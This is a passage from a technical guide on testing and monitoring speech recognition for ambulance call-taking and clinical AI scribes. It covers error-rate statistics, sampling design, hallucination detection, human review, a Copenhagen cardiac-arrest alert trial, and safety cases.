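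R can change with the mix of calls even if the software stays the same. If a storm raised the third type's share to 10% and lowered the first type's to 75%, R would rise to 2.55%. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each type of call along with R, so that anyone can recalculate R for a different mix.

The share of calls with each type of speech has to be estimated by listening to a random sample, because dispatch logs rarely record whether the caller was shouting. In a sample of 400 calls, an estimated share of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

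The error rates are harder to get. Published tests usually report WER, and no formula converts WER into the share of calls with a critical error. Even an error rate for critical facts doesn't give that share. If a call contains ten such facts and the software gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 9.6% of calls will have at least one critical error. Errors actually cluster in the worst calls, so the share would be lower, but measuring how much lower requires grading whole calls. Small test sets are another problem. OOD-Speech, for example, has only 44 minutes of telemedicine.

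### Calls unlike anything in the test

Some calls will not resemble any source in the test. If u is their share of all calls, and R is the estimated rate for the rest, the rate for the whole service lies between two limits:

(1 − u)R ≤ rate for all calls ≤ (1 − u)R + u

The lower limit assumes that none of the unfamiliar calls has a critical error, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. If R is 2.0% and 3% of calls resemble no tested source, the rate lies between 1.94% and 4.94%. The top of that range is unlikely, but results from the other 97% of calls cannot rule it out.

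Testing a small sample of the unfamiliar calls quickly narrows the three-point gap, which more testing on familiar types would leave unchanged. If testers grade 60 randomly chosen unfamiliar calls and find critical errors in 12, the 95% confidence interval for that group is about 11% to 32%. This puts the rate for all calls between about 2.3% and 2.9%.

These limits assume that the tested rates are exact and that each source resembles the calls it stands for. Recordings of acted shouting may be as loud as real emergency calls but differ in wording, so their error rate could be higher or lower than the rate on real calls.

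### How many calls it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose testers grade n calls and find no critical errors. If the true rate is p and the calls are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero failures in 300 calls puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls without a failure, and each failure raises the number of calls required.

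| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Calls needed to show a rate below 1% | Calls needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

Testers need far less speech to measure WER than to measure the rate of critical errors, because almost every recording contains some errors. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) puts the usual minimum for WER at two hours of transcribed speech. If calls last four minutes, two hours is 30 calls, and finding no critical errors in them is compatible with critical errors in almost 10% of all calls.

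At the same length, 3,000 calls come to 200 hours of audio, and checking and correcting the transcripts would take about 4,200 hours at the pace of Rakib and colleagues' telemedicine annotators. Graders can save much of that time by checking only the facts on the hazard list, though they still need to listen to the whole call. This doesn't produce a WER for those calls, but graders can measure WER on a smaller sample.

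The rule also assumes that graders catch every critical error. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Testers should also set the number of calls in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good will sometimes pass a product that should have failed.

### Why many clips from one speaker count for less

The rule of three needs independent calls, but test sets often contain many clips from each speaker. A voice that causes errors in one clip will probably cause them in the next, so the second clip adds less information than a clip from somebody new. The design effect measures the loss:

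design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of clips = number of clips / design effect

Here m is the number of clips per speaker. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if all of a speaker's clips succeed or fail together. If a test uses 30 clips from each of 100 speakers and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 3,000 clips give about as much information as 770 independent ones. If none has a critical error, the upper bound is about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent.

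Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated a nearly identical case, comparing two systems. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true difference between the systems only 69% of the time. The correct interval was about 1.9 times as wide, close to the square root of 3.9.

Their remedy is to resample whole speakers instead of clips. A program draws speakers at random, with repeats, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the result. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. On real recordings, this made the intervals for the difference between two systems about 1.5 times as wide for conversations and 2 times as wide for meetings. Those figures imply correlations of only 0.02 to 0.03, but even a weak correlation matters when there are an average of 60 clips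 per conversation and 190 per speaker in a meeting. If nobody has recorded who is speaking, testers can use the method in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) to estimate from the data which clips belong together.

Many published intervals still leave out variation between speakers. Mansoor and colleagues, for example, resampled individual dictations and state that their intervals describe only variation between dictations.

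WER can vary widely between speakers. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, calculated a separate WER for each of the 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester whose errors Harrington and colleagues had classified. The average was 9.88%, but individual WERs ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men had WERs between 6% and 8.5%. The worst-recognised man accounted for about 30% of all the errors, and without him the average would have been about 8%.

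If one speaker in 13 is this hard to recognise, a test with ten speakers has a 45% chance of including nobody like him. A test needs 38 speakers to bring that chance below 5%. The share is very uncertain, because finding one such speaker among 13 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 36%.

Wormald and Harrington looked for features of speech that would explain the differences. The worst-recognised man spoke quickly, at 6.0 syllables a second, but the best-recognised was nearly as fast, at 5.7. The man who hesitated and repeated himself most had an ordinary error rate, since most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um", which the software usually transcribed correctly. Wormald and Harrington think the worst result came from a combination of features, including slack articulation and many broken-off words. That is plausible, but with so few speakers and so many features, some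 combination was likely to fit. A service therefore can't assume that all its young local callers have the same error rate as the few it has tested.

Extra clips from the same people eventually stop helping. The effective number of clips can't exceed the number of speakers divided by the correlation ρ, so clips from 13 speakers with a correlation of 0.1 are never worth more than 130 independent clips. This matters most for dictation. If a hospital tests 3,000 notes from 30 doctors and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the notes are worth about 500 independent ones. Most emergency callers call only once, but each call-taker's voice, headset and way of asking questions recur across many calls, so testers should check for grouping by both caller and call-taker.

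### Estimating errors without reference transcripts

A service may have hundreds of thousands of recordings and the staff to transcribe only a few hundred. It can run a second recogniser on the rest at little cost and count how often the two disagree. Whenever they give different versions of the same fact, at least one of them is wrong. This gives a minimum:

average error rate of the two systems ≥ disagreement rate / 2

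The rate at which two systems disagree doesn't set a maximum for their error rate, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose each system gets 10% of addresses wrong, and for 6% of addresses both write the same wrong address. They then disagree on at most 8% of addresses, and half of that is 4%, well below the true error rate of 10%.

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, estimate WER from the disagreement between two recognisers. They compare a system's transcript with that of a second recogniser, chosen for its good average performance, and measure how well the transcript matches the audio using a model that represents both as lists of numbers. A statistical model trained on transcribed benchmarks then predicts the number of errors. Without the second recogniser, the prediction was off by about three words on average, up from about one.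 Removing the comparison with the audio made little difference, so the method depends mainly on disagreement between the recognisers.

They tried it on more than 40 speech recognition models, with four test sets that were not used to fit the statistical model. These are some of the results.

| System | Test speech | True WER | Estimated WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | Audiobooks with noise | 4.6% | 5.9% |
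| Whisper Large V3 | Mock consultations (PriMock57) | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Parakeet TDT 1.1B | Mock consultations (PriMock57) | 13.5% | 13.2% |
| Canary 1B | Accented parliament speech | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| Whisper Large V3 | Air traffic control | 64.7% | 73.9% |

The estimates were accurate for audiobooks but much less accurate for the consultations, where they understated the WER of all seven Whisper models by 3.4 to 6.7 points. Whisper Large V3 had the lowest estimated WER on the consultations, so a hospital relying on the estimates would have preferred it to Parakeet, whose true WER was five points lower. The paper gives the gap between Canary's true and estimated WER as 1.1 points, but the two figures it reports are 11.1 points apart.

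Shared errors could explain why the estimates were too low. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of hallucinations that people have identified in transcripts of difficult recordings, finds strong similarities in the text that different recognisers invent. Rare words, such as street names and drug names, are another source of error. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) used recognisers to check whether synthetic voices pronounced words correctly. Of the sentences that never passed the check, 69–80% contained a word that the recogniser also missed when a person said it. The paper recommends checking disputed rare words with a different family of recogniser or, better, with human listeners.

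The problem could grow as systems improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of language models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. The study didn't test speech recognition, but many new recognisers contain a language model. If they follow the same pattern, two excellent products could agree on most of their remaining mistakes. Pairing products with different designs and developers should help, but isn't guaranteed to.

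*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to predict models' accuracy on unfamiliar data without labelling it. Researchers measure how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on unfamiliar data, then plot one rate against the other. If the points for many pairs fall on a straight line, the models' accuracy usually follows almost the same line, so the plot also provides a partial check on whether the method will work. However, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of shift in the data. The method was also designed for classifiers, which give one answer per item, so a service would have to show that it works for whole transcripts.

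Other estimators learn to predict errors from the audio or the transcript alone. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (2024) reports that an estimator trained on one recogniser's output does badly on another's and will probably do worse on unfamiliar speech. The paper's own estimator, built to work with any recogniser, did better on such speech. Confidence scores can help flag single passages, but they are often too high to give a reliable estimate of the error rate.

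### Correcting automatic estimates with a human sample

Automatic scores are more useful in combination with human grades. The method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the human result for an unlucky sample. It needs an automatic judge that has marked every call, and people who have graded a random sample of the same calls:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (automatic rate in all calls − automatic rate in the sample)

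Suppose people find critical errors in 2.4% of 1,000 sampled calls. The judge flags 7.0% of those calls but only 6.5% of the service's other 20,000, which suggests the sample has slightly too many difficult ones. Giving the judge a weight, λ, of 0.23 lowers the estimate to about 2.3%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's usual mistakes appear in both automatic rates and cancel out.

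The savings are small when errors are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of human grades needed falls by roughly R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the automatic and human grades, not the square of the failure rate R. Its formulas give these savings if 2% of calls have a critical error and the pool of calls is very large.

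| Critical errors the judge catches | Safe calls it wrongly flags | Human grading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 18% |
| 100% | 5% | 28% |
| 80% | 1% | 49% |

Reducing false alarms saves more work than catching every error, because 98% of the calls are safe and even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. For the judge in the first row, setting the weight λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. The formulas assume that the sample is large enough for a normal approximation, which is doubtful if people have found only a handful of critical errors.

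### Designing a local pilot

All these methods need some transcribed and graded calls from the service itself. The safest way to get them is to run the product in the background for several weeks while staff work as usual without seeing its output. A bad transcript then can't harm anyone, and the test uses the real phone system and the exact version and settings the service would buy.

Before it starts, the service should write down the highest critical-error rate it would accept, how many calls it will grade and how it will choose them. If testers add extra calls of the rare types to the random sample, they can use the weights wₖ to restore the true proportions. The 95% margin of error for R is roughly

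1.96 × √(Σ wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of graded calls of type k. The table applies this to the invented service above, with 900 graded calls.

| Calls of each type | Margin for the whole service | Margin for the third type |
|---|---|---|
| 720, 135 and 45 (in proportion) | ±0.90 points | ±9.5 points |
| 572, 211 and 117 (most precise overall) | ±0.82 points | ±5.9 points |
| 300, 300 and 300 (equal) | ±0.98 points | ±3.7 points |

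An equal split is usually better because it measures distressed callers much more precisely and barely widens the overall margin. The formula is rough when a type has only a few failures, so testers should use an exact interval or resample the calls instead. If the same call-takers or doctors appear many times, testers also have to multiply the margins by the square root of the design effect.

Automatic scores can also guide which calls to grade. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, found that dividing items into groups and sampling each group separately can make estimates substantially more precise. A service could group calls by how much two recognisers disagree and grade more of the calls with high disagreement. It still has to grade a good number of the calls where they agree, because both recognisers can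 make the same mistake.

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) shows that a check of this kind is manageable. It used human transcripts of a stratified sample of 600 recordings and calculated each group's WER from the group's total errors and total words. A service should instead count critical errors by call, because pooling by words gives long calls more influence than short ones, and a short call may be the most urgent.

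The decision should depend on the upper end of the confidence interval. In the example, the estimate is 2.0% and the equal split gives an upper end of about 3.0%, so the product would pass a limit of 4% but not one of 2.5%. Even with the most precise split, the service would have to grade about 2,400 calls to reduce the margin of error to half a percentage point.

A pilot can also miss rare kinds of call. If one call in 1,000 comes from a person using an artificial voice box, a random sample of 900 has a 41% chance of containing none. A pilot run in spring won't include calls made during a winter flu epidemic. The service should list the kinds of call it knows the pilot missed, use past records to estimate what share of all calls they make up, and add that share to u so that the upper limit allows for them.

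## Catching errors while the system is in use

A product that passes a pilot will still make critical errors. If 2% of calls have one, a service that takes 100,000 calls a year will have 2,000 such calls. The software can flag some of these errors, and people can catch others.

### What a confidence score measures

Many speech recognition products give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest scores come from the decoder's probabilities for the tokens it wrote. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest token probability in each word, which worked better than the mean or the product. With this method, a drug name whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.40.

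Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that 80% of the words with a score of 0.8 are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort tokens into bands by score and add up the mismatch in each band:

ECE = Σ (share of all tokens in the band) × |share of them that are right − their average score|

*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested a medium-sized Whisper model on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. At signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 10 dB, 5.0% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence score of at least 0.7. This share hardly changed as the ratio fell to −5 dB, then rose to 22.4% in the heaviest noise, below −15 dB. Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations beforehand, so these figures exclude some of the worst output.

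The researchers then trained a small model to spot overconfident tokens and lower their scores. This cut the share of confident errors in the heaviest noise from 22.4% to 10.2%. But expected calibration error (ECE) doubled between −5 and 0 dB, from 0.038 to 0.076. A service that adjusts scores should therefore check the result on its own recordings, at the noise levels found in its calls.

Confidence scores also become less useful on unfamiliar speech. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often a correct word scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. For Whisper's raw scores, the figure was 86% on short sentences volunteers read aloud, but only 69% on dinner-party recordings. They then retrained a copy of Whisper to score each word of the finished transcript using the audio. This raised the figures to 94% and 90%, but the gain on European Parliament speech was small,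 from 74% to 77%.

Confidence scores from commercial systems have similar limits. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine systems on 90 English recordings. Depending on the system, the scores caught 36% to 64% of the wrong words, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. These results overstate how well the scores would work in use, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the errors. They also had to leave out 7,489 missing words, because a word the software omits, such as "not", has no score and so cannot be flagged.

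### Why invented text can score well

The decoder relies partly on the text it has already written, so "watching" is a likely word after "thank you for" whatever the microphone picks up. Most of a stock phrase can therefore score high even in silence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that the text Whisper invents for recordings without speech often consists of repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases and applause markers.

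Whisper has three internal checks, which measure the average token probability, how repetitive the text is and how likely it is that nobody spoke. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested them in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, using transcripts of real speech in which people had marked the hallucinations. A classifier using all three had an F1 score of only 23.6%. Searching for stock phrases known to be hallucinated, such as "thank you", was barely better than chance, presumably because people also say these phrases.

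A detector that used signals from inside Whisper's decoder did much better, finding about two-thirds of the hallucinations. Between 58% and 68% of its alarms were correct, depending on which of the paper's results one uses. A customer can't add such a detector to a product that doesn't expose its internal signals, so the supplier has to build it in. The paper's best result, an F1 score of 68.3%, came from a combination that also uses the reference transcript, which doesn't exist during a live call.

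Jasiński and colleagues compared three kinds of detector, and all of them missed 12% of the hallucinations. Almost all of these were single short words such as "was", so detectors might also miss an invented "not", which could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Withholding doubtful passages

Software abstains when it withholds or flags a doubtful passage instead of guessing. With a stricter threshold, it catches more errors but also withholds more usable text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) measured this trade-off in Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of family phone calls. The table scales three of the paper's results to 1,000 clips, 206 of which have hallucinations in their transcripts.

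| Detector | Clips withheld | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | Other clips withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty combined with attention | 244 | 126 | 80 | 118 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 382 | 171 | 35 | 211 |
| Classifier trained on attention | 760 | 198 | 8 | 562 |

The third detector misses almost nothing, but it flags three-quarters of the phone clips, and a transcript without them would be unusable. Waldendorf and colleagues trained it on European Parliament speech, where it flagged only 3.6% of clips. When they built the same type of classifier for another model, Voxtral-3B, it flagged 33% of the phone clips. A threshold that works on one kind of speech can therefore fail on another, and how badly depends on the model.

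The labels in this test are also imperfect, because the formula that assigned them detected only 44% of the hallucinations in a sample that people had checked. Some of the "other" clips probably contained invented text too.

Withholding only the doubtful words keeps the rest of the sentence. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained a small Whisper model to write a placeholder where it couldn't make out the speech. To decide how to score a gap, they showed 42 people pairs of transcripts, one with errors and one with gaps, and asked which was more reliable. From 980 answers, they estimated that a gap is about half as bad as a wrong word. Their score gives 1 point for a right word, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 for each word that a gap hides. If p is the probability that a word is right, guessing then pays when

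p − (1 − p) > −0.5, so p > 0.25

A scoring rule that rewards a guess with a 30% chance of being right is unsuitable for drug doses. The penalty for a wrong word would have to be 29 points for a gap to score better, on average, than a guess that is less than 95% likely to be right. A service should set this penalty separately for each fact on its hazard list, with some of the highest penalties for addresses and doses.

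On audiobooks, withholding words with low confidence raised the average score only from 0.860 to 0.865, while training the model to leave gaps raised it to 0.881. On speech that mixed English and Mandarin, the training raised the score far more, from −0.11 to 0.48. The gaps account for only part of that gain, because the training also raised the share of words transcribed correctly from 59% to 74%.

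### Asking the speaker again

A gap in the transcript is most useful while someone can still fill it. The best question to ask the speaker depends on why the software failed. If a lorry drowned out the street name, the caller should repeat it. If the line was clear but the software didn't recognise the name, repeating it may not help, so the caller should spell it.

In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a detector for each of these two causes and a third for missing words. They compared their method with a confidence measure at the same false alarm rate. On clear recordings of financial calls, their method found 57.96% of the wrong words, compared with 23.66% for the confidence measure. On accented English, the figures were 39.38% and 13.26%.

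These tests used recordings from the same collections as the detectors' training data. On GigaSpeech, which the detectors had not seen, their advantage over the confidence measure shrank to 29.70% against 26.02%, and on one set of spoken instructions the confidence measure did better. The missing-word detector found 20% to 63% of dropped words, depending on how the researchers had distorted the sound, which is still useful because confidence scores can't find any.

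A language model then used the detectors' output to ask up to three rounds of questions. The WER fell from 17.57% to 12.12% on noisy financial calls and from 6.08% to 4.72% on Indian-accented English. On clear read speech, a language model that corrected the transcript without asking questions did about as well, so questions are mainly useful when there is noise or an unfamiliar accent.

Another language model answered the questions in place of a real user, and a clean synthetic voice read out its replies. When the voice imitated the original accented speakers, the improvement on Indian-accented English shrank by about a third. A real caller at the roadside would also have to answer over the same traffic noise that caused the first error.

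Three rounds of questions could use up time an emergency caller needs, so the software shouldn't question callers itself. It should show the call-taker the doubtful word with a short suggestion, such as "ask for spelling", but only for facts on the hazard list. The call-taker can then decide whether the address or the chest compressions come first. An ambient scribe can save its questions for the end of the appointment, while the patient is still in the room.

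### Checking the note against the transcript

Scribes offer one more chance to catch errors automatically, when the software turns the transcript into a note. The June 2026 noise test of scribes, *Beyond WER*, tried an evidence check with three steps:

1. A language model drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each field that matters for safety.
2. The same model, with different instructions, removes anything that the transcript doesn't support.
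3. A simple program deletes any quotation that doesn't appear exactly in the transcript, then blanks every high-stakes field that has no quotation left.

In steady noise at 5 dB, the check cut the number of unsafe notes from 110 of 272 (40.44%) to 91 (33.46%). Without added noise, 37 notes were unsafe, so the check undid only about a quarter of the increase caused by the noise. With background speech at 5 dB, it cut the number from 249 (91.54%) to 193 (70.96%).

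The check compares the note with the transcript, not with the audio. When Whisper transcribed "I take Metformin" though nobody had said it, a note quoting those words exactly could still pass. The check also can't restore anything missing from the transcript. This design reduces unsupported claims but leaves more fields blank. An allergy field could be empty because the doctor never asked or because the check deleted the answer, and the note should show the clinician which. A stronger version could send the audio for each quotation to a second recogniser from a different developer.

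### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer who can't hear the speech has little chance of noticing a plausible wrong word. This applies to an ambulance crew that receives only the text, and to a doctor checking a scribe's note after the supplier has deleted the recording, because nobody can then replay a doubtful word.

Reviewers miss many transcription errors even when they can hear the speech. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 people to correct German transcripts with a WER of around 6% while the audio played, without stopping or replaying it. They removed 47% of the errors with no highlighting, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words as doubtful, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences were well within what chance could produce. With the lighter highlighting, people directed more of their edits at the underlined words, but the transcripts ended up no more accurate.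 Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it.

Catching errors during an emergency call is more like live captioning than unhurried proofreading. In Zhou and colleagues' study of notes dictated in 2016, professional transcriptionists cut the error rate by about 95%. Training, time and the chance to replay the audio probably explain much of that reduction, and a call-taker doesn't have the extra time.

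Draft notes from scribes usually contain errors for reviewers to catch. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error and another in which 26.3% of key clinical facts were missing or wrong. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how a scribe working in Dutch turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". The same clinic once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a heart patient's draft note. The errors that staff miss are probably more plausible, and a list of the errors they noticed can't include them.

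A well-written draft may also influence what the reviewer remembers. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried that a summary could sway the clinician's reasoning, and one scribe had recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. The study collected opinions and didn't measure how often such over-reliance happens.

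Checking takes time, and saving time is a main reason for buying an AI scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. If a doctor sees 16 patients in that time, one extra minute of checking per note would use up the whole saving. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency department visits, in which doctors spent longer in their notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. A hospital that reports minutes saved should therefore also report how many errors remain in the signed notes.

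### The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts

Better software helps only if people act on its output. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. One model turned the call into text, and another estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer determined at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

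The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests that the software had detected.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes | 0.90 |

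None of these differences was statistically significant, although the software detected 85.0% of arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, the software raised the alarm about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen.

False alarms are a likely reason. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were for real arrests, against 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts. The alerts also came with no explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher couldn't check whether the software had picked up "not breathing" or misheard something. Acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests over the whole study but required 1,519 more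 emergency ambulance dispatches, a 2.7% increase that some services might accept.

Alerts may still be useful despite the trial's result. Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better. Dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts during the same period, so they could have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them.

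The main analysis left out arrests that the software missed, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less watchful when no alert appeared. A service that introduces alerts or live transcripts should examine the calls its software misses separately. It should also measure what staff do when the software is on, because the software's accuracy alone would have suggested a benefit that this trial didn't find.

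### Monitoring, suspension and fallback

Callers, phone networks and software versions change after the pilot. Each week, a program should pick a random sample of calls, and staff should transcribe the important facts from the audio before they see the machine's version. A second sample should come from complaints, staff corrections and passages that the software withheld. This second sample will contain more errors, but only the random sample can show whether the error rate is changing.

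Confidence scores are more useful for monitoring overall accuracy than for finding single errors. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have a higher WER on all nine systems, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.88. Watching for a sudden fall in the average across all calls is therefore an easy way to spot a problem early, for instance after a change to the phone system. But a new version of the software can change the scores without changing its accuracy, so staff need to listen to some calls before drawing conclusions.

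The service should report errors separately for children, older callers, people with different accents and people calling in a second language. It should also report withheld passages by group, because software could keep its error rate low by leaving gaps when callers have unfamiliar accents. A weekly sample of 100 calls may include only a few from a small group, so the service should combine several months of samples or sample more of that group's calls.

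The service should write down its rules for suspending the software before the software goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad week. Suppose the service accepts critical errors in 2% of calls and grades 100 randomly chosen calls a week. If the rate stays at 2%, six or more of those calls will contain a critical error by chance about once in 65 weeks. If the rate triples to 6%, this will happen in 56% of weeks, so the service will usually notice within two weeks.

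| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A transcription error affects an emergency response or a treatment | Suspend that use until staff have found the cause |
| Six or more of the 100 sampled calls have a critical error | Suspend, then grade a larger sample |
| One group of callers has a much higher error rate | Warn staff now, and suspend if a larger sample confirms it |
| The supplier changes the model, the prompt or the voice activity detector | Run the new version in the background until it passes the test |
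| The live transcript freezes or falls behind | Clear the screen and tell the call-taker |

Staff must be able to work without the transcript at any moment. In the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only 169,049 of 226,130 calls, because the servers were too small and kept going down. Dispatchers could still handle the other quarter because their normal procedure didn't depend on the alerts. Working without the software would be harder in a centre where staff had stopped taking their own notes.

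Call-takers should keep typing the address themselves, and the service should switch the transcript off for some shifts so they stay in practice. A frozen transcript is especially risky because it can look as if the caller has stopped talking. In clinics, an automated scribe that stops working without warning may leave the doctor with no record of the appointment. The screen should show whether the scribe is recording, and doctors should write down doses and allergies themselves as they come up.

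## Making the safety case and meeting the rules

After testing a product, a service still has to convince others, such as its board or an inspector, that the product is safe enough to use. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Suppose a service claims that its live transcripts rarely get the address wrong. Its evidence is that graders found three wrong addresses in 900 calls, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Its argument is that this evidence supports the claim because the calls were a random sample of the service's own calls, the graders listened to the audio, and staff will use the same product that the graders tested. If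 any of these statements is false, the result no longer supports the claim.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. Each of its six stages adds part of the argument and the evidence for it.

| AMLAS stage | What the team has to show | Example for live call transcripts |
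|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the component does, and in which system and setting | The text appears beside a call-taker who also hears the caller |
| Safety requirements | Limits for the model, based on the hazards of the whole system | A maximum share of calls with a wrong address |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Calls from every kind of line and caller, with checked transcripts |
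| Model learning | Why the developers chose and trained the model as they did | Reasons for choosing a design that can transcribe live |
| Verification | That the model meets its limits on data the developers haven't used | Results on a sealed set of the service's calls |
| Deployment | That it still meets them as part of the working system | Tests through the real phone system, then monitoring |

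The safety requirements have to be based on the hazards. A target word error rate of 10% would not qualify if it was chosen to match competing products, because nobody has linked that rate to a harm.

A service that buys a finished product can't complete the stages on data and model learning itself, since only the supplier knows how it trained the model. If the supplier won't share that information, the service should record the gap and do more testing of its own. More testing only partly makes up for the gap, because without details of the training data, testers may not know which kinds of speech were rare in it and where to look for failures.

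Safety cases can also become paperwork that nobody questions. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. A service can reduce this risk by asking somebody outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false, and by publishing what they find.

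### A worked case for live call transcripts

Take an invented ambulance service that answers 100,000 medical calls a year and wants its call-takers to see a live transcript. Its main claim could be:

*Version 4.2 of the product, on the supplier's servers and with the recorded settings, does not increase the risk of a late or wrong response to medical calls at this service, provided that call-takers hear every call, type the address themselves and receive no automatic alerts.*

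If the service later lets the software fill in the address, the claim no longer covers how staff use it, and the service needs a new safety case.

The hazards, which staff listed before testing, include a wrong address, a reversed statement about breathing, invented text during a silence, and a frozen screen. The service then needs evidence for several smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What public benchmarks add |
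|---|---|---|
| Critical errors are rare | A graded random sample of the service's calls | They help rule out weak products |
| They are also rare for distressed callers and those with local accents | Extra graded calls from each group | They suggest which groups to check first |
| The text fits the way call-takers work | Simulated calls with and without the text | Nothing |
| Call-takers notice wrong text in time | Simulated calls with planted errors | Nothing |
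| Work continues if the text stops | Unannounced switch-offs during simulated calls | Nothing |
| Staff use only versions that have passed the test | A version number stored with every transcript | Nothing |
| Staff report errors, and managers act on them | Reports compared with the errors found by weekly sampling | Nothing |

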